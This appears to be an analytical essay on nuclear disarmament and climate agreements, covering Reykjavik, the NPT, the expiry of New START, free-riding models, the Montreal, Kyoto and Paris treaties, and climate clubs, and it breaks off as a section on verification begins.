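By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of warheads and could disarm together, so neither had to go first. That January, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the idea as propaganda, but Ronald Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016).

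Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the Russian record of their last session, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan offered to halve long-range weapons in five years and scrap all offensive ballistic missiles in ten. When Gorbachev objected that this left out bombers, Reagan asked whether they should eliminate every nuclear weapon, including battlefield systems, and Gorbachev agreed. They were ready to have their negotiators in Geneva work out the details.

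The deal failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev were both willing to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years, but Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the shield to the laboratory during that time, and Reagan wanted to be free to test it elsewhere. Reagan compared the shield to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas. He said it would protect everyone if a madman built a bomb, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev did not believe the offer and thought the United States could deploy the shield just as the last Soviet missiles disappeared.

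Gorbachev's fear of a missile shield made more sense when arsenals were small. A shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads is nearly useless against 10,000, because 1,000 get through. Against 20 warheads that a state has hidden or hurriedly rebuilt, it lets through only two. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads, but a country that had scrapped its missiles would have no way to launch them.

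Both leaders also said they would face domestic criticism if they made concessions. Reagan said that if he gave way, "it will definitely hurt me badly at home", and added that Gorbachev's critics ended up in prison. Gorbachev answered that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space while he was destroying his missiles, which suggests that even an autocrat could not ignore the officials around him.

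In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) argue that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula within three weeks. But the Politburo notes they cite show a smaller concession, which would have allowed tests in the air and at ground sites but still not in space. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that scrapping ballistic missiles alone would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. Even if Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the word "laboratory", they would still have faced the Chiefs and the Senate, and then Britain, France and China, which had nuclear weapons and were not part of the talks.

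### A duty to negotiate

Most nuclear-armed states already have a weak legal obligation to pursue abolition. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

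Lawyers and diplomats disagree about what Article VI requires. Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, concludes from the article's last part that states need not abolish nuclear weapons until they are ready to give up armies and navies too. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion. The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar reads the opinion as making this duty independent of conventional disarmament. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais accepts that the duty exists but points out that it has no deadline.

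The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. This matters more than the legal argument, because a state can negotiate forever without breaking a promise to negotiate. The non-nuclear states lost their best means of pressure in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states accepted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. By Perkovich and Acton's count, they had carried out at most four by 2009. The British historian Lawrence Freedman thought the damage came less from a breach of the treaty than from the "cynical disdain" of governments that enforced other states' obligations while neglecting their own.

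### Banning the weapons first

Frustrated by this record, 122 states voted in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

The treaty addresses the question of who goes first by letting a nuclear-armed state either destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them on an agreed schedule, within a ten-year limit set by the members. But the state would be bound whether or not its rivals joined. Baruch's two main concerns were verification and punishment, and the treaty leaves much of the verification to be worked out later and creates no new way to punish violators.

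Miles criticizes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons for mostly repeating what its members had already promised. Nearly all of them had already agreed not to possess nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the bans on hosting another country's nuclear weapons and on threatening to use nuclear weapons are new. If a US ally such as Germany joined, it would have to have American nuclear bombs removed from its territory.

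The ban's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that governments find them harder to keep. In the 2009 debate, the retired Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang argued that states should outlaw the weapons first, as they had outlawed chemical and biological weapons, and then work out the remaining steps under legal and moral pressure. Perkovich and Acton replied that Iraq had used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s despite a global ban on its use, and that the major powers had done almost nothing about it.

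Stigma does seem to discourage governments from using nuclear weapons, but they can respect that taboo and still keep their arsenals. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and attributed much of this restraint to the taboo.

### What nuclear weapons do for their owners

Nuclear-armed governments believe their weapons prevent large wars. No two great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and the former Pentagon official Frank Miller argued in a 2009 debate that nuclear weapons are a large part of the reason. Nuclear weapons also compensate for weak conventional forces. Pakistan cannot match India's army, and North Korea cannot match the combined forces of South Korea and the United States. Abolition would therefore weaken some states much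 more than others, and the United States, which has the strongest conventional forces, would gain most. An American president could use this advantage to argue for abolition at home, but it would give Russian and Chinese officials a reason to refuse.

It is hard to say how much the weapons have contributed to peace. Schelling's list of wars includes the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israeli forces in 1973 and the war that Argentina started with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The other side's nuclear weapons deterred neither attacker, perhaps because both had limited aims. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) goes further and cites Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, who explained the lack of a US-Soviet war without mentioning nuclear deterrence. A government can't test how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons. If it thinks there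 is even a moderate chance that Miller is right, it will hesitate to give up its arsenal.

American nuclear weapons also protect allies, including Japan and South Korea. If the United States disarmed, these allies would have to rely on its conventional forces alone or arm themselves. Some might build their own bombs, so a step towards abolition could increase the number of nuclear-armed states. Perkovich and Acton accept that Washington would have to consult its allies throughout and convince them that conventional deterrence was robust.

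Prestige is a weaker reason, though some leaders have been frank about it. In 1946 Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. Germany and Japan have a great deal of influence without the bomb. The weapons look like a mark of rank because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, but the founders of the United Nations chose those members before four of them had the bomb.

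### Would a disarmed world race to rearm?

All these arguments concern what states would lose by disarming. Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize partly for his work on deterrence, asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer from nuclear war. Switzerland hardly has a standing army, he wrote, but it could have one tomorrow. Similarly, a disarmed nuclear power would still have its scientists, its designs and perhaps some hidden material, so what matters is how many weapons it could build and how fast. The United States needed about five years to build its first bombs during the Second World War. Schelling thought that India, having done it once, might need only a few weeks.

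He then imagined a crisis between two such states, each knowing that the other can rebuild and fearing that it has started. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of a refrigerator, so neither can rely on inspectors to rule out a secret stock. Both begin to rearm in self-defence. The first to finish can bomb the other's nuclear facilities, demand that it stop work and admit inspectors, or attack its leadership and call for surrender. He concluded that this "would be a nervous world", in which both governments would keep rebuilding plans ready for immediate use and rehearse them in peacetime, because whoever finished second would be at the winner's mercy.

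Abolition is a stag hunt with a very bad outcome for a state that wrongly trusts its rival. In the earlier example, a state that might not survive being caught unarmed had to be about 92% sure that its rival would show restraint. Two governments might reach that level of trust in quiet times but would lose it in a crisis, when it mattered most. Large, well-hidden arsenals avoid this problem because a rival gains little by building a few more bombs.

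Bollfrass replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs can do. He argued that destroying cities has seldom won wars and that a few bombs are poorly suited to defeating armies, so the first state to rearm would gain less than Schelling supposed. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to be able to build a weapon quickly. In his view, the great powers would have disarmed only after settling their worst disputes and building a system that could punish violators quickly.

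His last point is his strongest, but in making it he comes close to conceding the case. If abolition is safe only among states that have stopped threatening each other, the difficulty is getting them to stop. Good relations can also turn bad after the weapons are gone. Relations between Russia and the West turned bad within a generation of the Cold War's end.

### Two remedies that conflict

Some abolitionists accept that states could rebuild their weapons and want to use that ability as a deterrent. The American writer Jonathan Schell proposed this in 1984 as "weaponless deterrence". If every former nuclear power can rebuild quickly, he argued, none gains much by cheating, because its rivals would soon catch up. Thomas Schelling had explored a similar idea in 1962, and in 2009 he suggested that states in a crisis might agree to rearm together, up to a small number of weapons each.

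Other proposals aim to make disarmament irreversible. States would destroy the warheads, dilute the uranium, convert the plutonium to a form that is hard to recover, and close the factories. Rebuilding would then take years, and inspectors would have more time to notice an attempt.

These two remedies conflict. Suppose that one state secretly keeps 20 bombs. It has a monopoly until its rivals rebuild, which might take four weeks if they can rebuild quickly, or two years if they have dismantled everything thoroughly. Thorough dismantling therefore makes a hidden stock more valuable, even though it protects against a state that starts from nothing. The ability to rebuild quickly protects against a hidden stock but creates the race that Schelling feared. Abolition could combine the two remedies safely only if inspectors could be nearly certain that nobody had kept any bombs or material.

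### The risk of keeping the weapons

The dangers of disarmament have to be weighed against those of deterrence, which might fail through accident or misjudgment. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Small risks of this kind add up. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is p, the chance of at least one in n years is

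1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.5%, this comes to about 39% over a century. Freedman similarly wrote that 60 years of self-restraint could hardly be expected to continue for another 60.

The size of the war also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that today's arsenals carry a 0.5% yearly chance of a war that kills a billion people, which is an average of 5 million deaths a year. In a disarmed world, suppose the yearly chance of nuclear use is four times as high, at 2%, but the few bombs available kill 5 million people. That is an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If the loss of deterrence also adds a 1% yearly chance of a conventional war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people, the average rises by 700,000, to 800,000 deaths a year. Abolition could therefore save lives even if Schelling is right that it makes nuclear use more likely.

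But if the chance of nuclear war today is 0.05% a year instead of 0.5%, the first figure falls to 500,000 and deterrence does better than abolition. Nobody can measure this probability well enough to say which estimate is closer. People who worry mostly about catastrophic risk have more reason to favour abolition, because a few rebuilt bombs could not kill a tenth of humanity, though states racing to rebuild might make more than a few.

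Reducing arsenals towards zero also creates dangers. If a surprise attack could destroy 95% of a rival's weapons, a state with 1,500 warheads would have 75 left to retaliate with, and a state with 100 would have five. Miles warns that such small forces would make both surprise attacks and missile defences more tempting. States could address this by hiding their remaining weapons, for example on submarines, but that would make the weapons harder to inspect.

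### Must politics change first?

Many sceptics conclude that governments must settle their disputes before they can give up their weapons. An American commission on nuclear strategy reported in 2009 that abolition would require "a fundamental transformation of the world political order". Costlow (2023), in *Why the Deep Nuclear Reductions Movement Should Focus on Russia and China*, quotes Winston Churchill's remark that "When you have peace you will have disarmament." Perkovich and Acton favour abolition, but they also wrote that nuclear-armed states could not envisage the last step, a ban, until they had settled or stabilised their conflicts over places such as Taiwan and Kashmir.

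A treaty doesn't necessarily make rivals friendlier. Costlow writes that relations between Washington and Moscow improved before the treaties of 1972 and 1987, and worsened before SALT II failed. He adds that Japan's navy came to believe that war with the United States was inevitable while the Washington Naval Treaty was in force.

Perkovich and Acton prefer a process in which small steps in politics and disarmament reinforce each other. One of their contributors, the German scholar Harald Müller, recalled that in 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to admit foreign observers to its military exercises. Nobody expected this to lead to German unification, which came four years later after a series of political and military changes. The example shows that major political changes can become possible quickly, though the observers were surely a small part of the reason for unification.

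The sceptics are right about abolition, but they sometimes apply their argument to partial cuts, which don't require states to settle their disputes first. By Miles's own figure, the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by about 85%, even though the disputes over Taiwan and Kashmir remain unsettled. The Obama administration thought that both countries could safely cut their deployed long-range warheads by another third. Two Japanese contributors to the 2009 debate, Takaya Suto and Hirofumi Tosaki, warned that demanding security first can become a pretext for doing nothing.

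### The end of New START

That further one-third cut was never made, and the treaty that set the existing limits is no longer in force. New START's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads was 74% below the limit in the first START treaty of 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the West was seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits.

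In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than half a century no agreement limited the two largest arsenals.

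The offer's weakness was that it did not include a return to inspections, but the United States would still have given up little by accepting it. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead objected that real arms control was impossible without China, whose stockpile was growing fast. China's foreign ministry replied that its forces were "not at all on the same scale", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*.

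### What would be fair to China?

Several rules for limiting the three largest arsenals sound fair in the abstract. The table applies them to a rounded 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and to 620 for China, an estimate from Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops at present levels | 5,000 | 5,000 | 620 | China stays eight times smaller |
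| Everyone cuts by half | 2,500 | 2,500 | 310 | China may doubt that enough would survive an attack |
| Everyone scraps 500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 120 | China loses four-fifths of its force, the others a tenth |
| Everyone may have 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | China may build 380 more, and the United States faces 2,000 |

Each rule treats the three states equally in one respect and unequally in another. China prefers to judge by arsenal size, so it says the two states with the largest arsenals should cut first. American officials look at how the arsenals are changing, and at the prospect of having to deter two large nuclear rivals at once.

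Some American strategists think their country needs as many weapons as its rivals combined. If Russia wanted the same, no treaty could satisfy both. Let the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals be a, r and c. The two demands are

a ≥ r + c and r ≥ a + c.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2c, so China would have to have no weapons. If China made the same demand, all three states would need to have zero weapons to satisfy everyone, and a few hidden bombs would matter most at that level.

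The negotiators would also have to agree on which warheads to count. China is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage, so a limit on deployed warheads, like the one in New START, would barely constrain its arsenal. Russia says that any wider treaty should include Britain and France, which are American allies with a few hundred warheads each.

As of 2026, China has not said how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before it would join in disarmament. Many plans for abolition assume that it would join once they were down to 1,000 warheads each, but Perkovich and Acton found no evidence for this in 2009. Pan agreed that the question was legitimate and said China had a lot of homework to do on it. Without a figure from China, an American president who wanted deep cuts could not tell the Senate what China would do in return. If China named one, even a low one,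 the United States and Russia would have something to bargain over.

### The 2026 review and the Shenzhen declaration

At their review conference in New York in April and May 2026, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. They disagreed mainly about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards. The conference president then tried to save at least an agreement on how to run future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

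*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to methodically remove specific disarmament commitments from the conference's draft. The last version asked them only for a "constructive dialogue" that might make later talks easier. So even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would have produced no promise to cut weapons. The next review conference is in 2031.

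In the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026, the United States, China and Russia promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for them and no limits on weapons. The Korea Times reports that working-level officials will stay in touch.

In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who campaigns for disarmament, points out that China, Russia and the United States promised more in a January 2022 statement with Britain and France than in the Shenzhen text. The 2022 statement named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, and the Shenzhen text omitted that goal. Russia invaded Ukraine the month after the 2022 statement. The five countries have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 but have not agreed to remove any warheads.

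## Is economic power easier to give up than military power?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 suggests that governments give up money more easily than weapons. Every member of the United Nations has agreed under the protocol to stop making the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though this forced chemical companies and refrigerator makers to change their products. By contrast, nine states still have nuclear weapons.

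Greenhouse gas emissions are a counterexample to the idea that economic power is easier to give up than military power. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that emissions had grown by 32% by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the target for themselves, and all missed it.

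A country that burns less coal pays the whole cost, while the benefit of a cooler climate goes to everyone. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, enjoying other countries' cuts without making its own. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how strong this temptation is. If each extra ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of that. If it considers only its own interest, it will charge its polluters $2.50 a ton. The average charge across the world's actual economies comes to about 12% of the worldwide damage.

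### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep even though no higher authority compels it to. The economist Scott Barrett modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and worked through a simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). In that version, N identical countries each decide whether to cut their pollution. Cutting costs a country c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. If c is greater than b, no country will cut alone.

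Now let k countries sign a treaty and decide together. If they all cut, each of them gets

kb − c,

so cutting is worth their while only if kb is at least c. The treaty therefore needs c/b members, rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose there are 100 countries, and each one that cuts its pollution gives every country a benefit (b) of 1 at a cost to itself (c) of 2.5. Three countries sign, and each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose its gain. This gives the three a reason to stay, but a fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying out and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining. Yet if all 100 countries cut their pollution, each would get 97.5.

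The table shows what happens as cutting becomes more expensive.

| Cost of cutting (c) | Each country's gain if all 100 cut | Countries that sign | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 97.5 | 3 | 3% |
| 59.5 | 40.5 | 60 | 60% |
| 99.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100% |

In Barrett's model, when cutting emissions costs each country 59.5, a treaty collapses unless it has 60 members, so each of the 60 members knows that if it leaves, the others will stop cutting. When the cost is 99.5, every country signs, but each gains only 0.5. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries will fully co-operate under a self-enforcing treaty only when they have little to gain from it.

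Repeated dealings don't solve the problem as easily among many states as they do between two. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that discovers cheating does better by arming too. But suppose all 100 countries are cutting at a cost of 2.5 each, and one stops. The other 99 could threaten to stop permanently too, but they would then get nothing, whereas each would still get 99 − 2.5 = 96.5 if they all kept cutting. The cheat knows they would probably keep cutting, so the threat is unlikely to deter it.

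Barrett also distinguishes joining a treaty from complying with it. International custom obliges states to comply with treaties they have joined, but not to join them. A member can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so a penalty that deters members from leaving will also deter them from cheating.

The countries in this model are identical and either cut or don't. Real countries differ enormously in size and can cut a little, and economists who make other assumptions about costs have found that treaties with many more members can be stable. The model still helps explain why the number of signatures on a treaty is a poor measure of its success.

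### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and related chemicals. These chemicals thin the ozone layer, which then lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and Barrett calculated that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. In the model's terms, c was below b for these countries, so they barely needed a treaty to restrain one another. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements.

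Factories could move to countries outside the Montreal Protocol, so members agreed not to trade with non-members in the banned chemicals or in products containing them. According to Barrett, members never had to impose this trade ban because the threat was enough. Poorer countries got easier limits at first, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries paid the poorer countries' costs of complying. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Since CFCs also trap heat, the treaty had by then reduced greenhouse gas emissions by about four times as much as the world's main climate treaty was meant to.

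The fund changed the free-rider problem but did not remove it. Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the task became getting rich countries to pay poor ones. Each rich country would still have preferred that the others pay, but the sums were small and the benefits large.

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Five months before the agreement, the US Senate had voted 95–0 to oppose any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

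Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. Granting it kept them in the treaty but weakened it. Russia's limit was so loose that its 2005 emissions were 29% below it, mainly because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said leaving would save about C$14 billion.

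Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was too weak to make Canada meet its target. A country that emitted 100 tons too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period, but it could offset this penalty by demanding an easier target for that period before agreeing to it. In Nordhaus's simulations that began with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, the treaty collapsed every time.

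Trade agreements are easier to enforce than climate agreements because an injured country can retaliate against the offender alone. Retaliating with extra greenhouse gas emissions would warm every country. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed to win in the 2004 election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect.

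The 2015 Paris Agreement avoided the quarrel over targets by letting each country set its own, with no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, including China and India. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). It has also announced that it will leave the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. No other country has followed it out of either. This shows some loyalty to the agreement, but a country that chooses its own target also gains little by leaving.

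The annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. The Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* notes that this had not happened since Copenhagen in 2009. The European Union, Britain and several countries that are especially vulnerable to warming rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels. The United States sent nobody. Delegates adopted 46 narrower decisions, including some on finance and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

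The rejected text estimated that the world would warm by just over 2.5°C if every country carried out its current plans, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement after fossil fuel debate*. Projections before the Paris Agreement were above 4°C. The treaty doesn't explain all of the difference, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper over the same period. Cheap substitutes may be slowly helping the climate, as they helped the ozone layer.

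### Does fear of a catastrophe help?

Many dangers of warming grow gradually, but some may arrive suddenly once the world passes a threshold, such as the point at which a large ice sheet starts an unstoppable collapse. If everyone knew where the threshold was, each country might see that its own free-riding could bring disaster on itself. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten, with instructions that did not mention the climate.

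Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, plus €20 that they could lose but not spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten group members. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged how much they would contribute themselves, but neither was binding.

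The target was 150 chips, so each of the ten students had a fair share of 15, which cost €6. If the other nine bought theirs, a student who skipped the five expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15, because the group would miss the target. The students therefore had a strong financial reason to keep their pledges, and eight of ten groups reached the target. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. Another ten groups had the same target, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded.

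In the other 20 groups, a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. None of these groups avoided the loss. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, although they had proposed targets averaging about 166. Most students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

The collapse happened because the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the possible loss was as large as before. Within that range, one more chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), plus the usual €0.05, so the buyer got back €0.20 on a chip that cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten students together.

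A narrow range of uncertainty should therefore do much less harm. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip within the range lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If it lies between 140 and 160, each chip is worth only €0.80. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested these ranges on 500 students. With the narrower range, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. With the wider range, all ten groups suffered it.

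The players were students in a single game for a few euros, so governments may behave differently. Some students behaved better than the theory predicted, and most bought some chips even with the widest range. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which discusses several such experiments, finds that people co-operate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Still, scientists are unlikely to locate a climate threshold as precisely as the experiments suggest is necessary. One estimate cited in the 2012 paper puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

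### Making it expensive to stay out

If climate damage is too uncertain to deter free-riders, governments could penalize them. Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Up to a point, a tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so members would be willing to carry out the threat.

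Nordhaus gives the example of a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton that every rich country except the United States has joined. The figures are yearly effects on the United States, in 2011 dollars.

| Tariff on non-members | If the United States joins | If it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $1.2 billion | Gains $7.0 billion | Stay out |
| 4% | Gains $35.5 billion | Loses $8.6 billion | Join |

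Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3% brought in nearly every region, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, because a higher carbon price makes joining much more expensive but doesn't change what the tariff costs a country that stays out.

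That is a serious limitation, because if every region joined, emissions would fall by only 18% at $25 and 36% at $50, compared with 72% at $100. Cheaper clean technology would make these cuts larger, but at the costs Nordhaus assumed, the club works best for moderate cuts.

The model also assumes that non-members will not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to forbid retaliation, and warned that the plan could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. The danger is greater than one might expect from the low tariffs, because in the American example $36.7 billion of the benefit of joining comes from the tariffs the United States would charge non-members, which gives them an obvious reason to retaliate. Since 2025 the United States has also raised tariffs on most of its trading partners for reasons unrelated to the climate, which makes a promise of open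 trade harder to believe.

Barrett adds that harsh penalties are often less believable than mild ones, and asks who would have the right to decide what each country owes. A poor country might see the climate club as a way for rich countries to make it pay for a problem they mostly caused. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose.

Starting a club is hard too, because a tariff imposed by a few small economies puts little pressure on other countries. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, conclude that if countries decide separately whether to link trade to the climate, they face at best a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which each will act only if it expects enough others to do so. A large first member such as the European Union would help, and it already charges importers of steel,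 cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. But Nordhaus found that charges based on the carbon in traded goods do little to make countries join, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

### What a state risks by going first

Giving up economic power requires less trust than giving up military power because being cheated is less dangerous. When Canada broke its promise under Kyoto, it put no other member in danger. A country that had cut its emissions while Canada did not was a little poorer than it might have been, but it could safely change its policy the following year, unlike a state that disarms while its rival hides missiles. Inspectors can therefore take years to discover cheating on an economic agreement without the delay causing a disaster.

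Economic losses are also easier to compensate. A factory owner who loses money can be repaid, as the Montreal fund showed, but no sum would have replaced the security that Ukraine hoped to get from the Budapest Memorandum. Compensation is harder to fund when the losses are very large. According to estimates cited at Antalya, developing countries need $305 billion a year just to adapt to a warmer climate. The Montreal fund raised less than 1% of that amount in its first 17 years combined.

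Arms control has an advantage over climate agreements because it can work with fewer participants. Two states can make a useful agreement about missiles, and if one cheats, the other can respond directly. Almost 200 countries emit greenhouse gases, and any of them can leave the work to the rest. China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia produce more than half of the world's carbon dioxide, which makes the problem smaller than that figure suggests, but each still receives only part of the benefit of its own cuts. Bechtel and Scheve found that participation also affects voters' support for climate agreements.

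The record does not show that economic power is generally easier to give up than military power. What a state would lose matters more than whether the loss is military or economic. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, but most of the scrapped warheads were surplus. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. Coal and oil were useful to whole economies, and for a long time they had no cheap replacement.

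Giving up economic power sometimes means giving up military power too. If two rivals have equal economies growing by 3% a year, and one accepts limits that slow its growth to 2%, the other's economy will be about 22% larger after 20 years. It could then pay for armed forces about 22% larger with the same share of output. Powell's test for relative gains applies here because the rival could turn the extra wealth into weapons. Moderate climate policy hardly raises this worry. In Nordhaus's example, a carbon price of $25 would cost the United States $11.9 billion a year, less than 0.1% of its 2011 output.

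Limits on particular industries, however, can also reduce military power. A country that closes its steelworks and shipyards may be unable to replace the ships it loses in a long war, and limits on advanced AI could affect both growth and weapons. Oil and gas sales pay for a large part of the Russian government's budget, including its war in Ukraine, so a worldwide end to fossil fuels would weaken Russia militarily as well as economically. A fund that replaced the lost income would help pay for the Russian army.

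## Can compliance be checked without exposing a state's secrets?

Inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can use. This is called the transparency-security trade-off. A government that admits inspectors to a missile factory, for example, may show them how its missiles work, how fast it can build them and where to strike in a war. Reporting how much coal the country burns, by contrast, tells an enemy very little.

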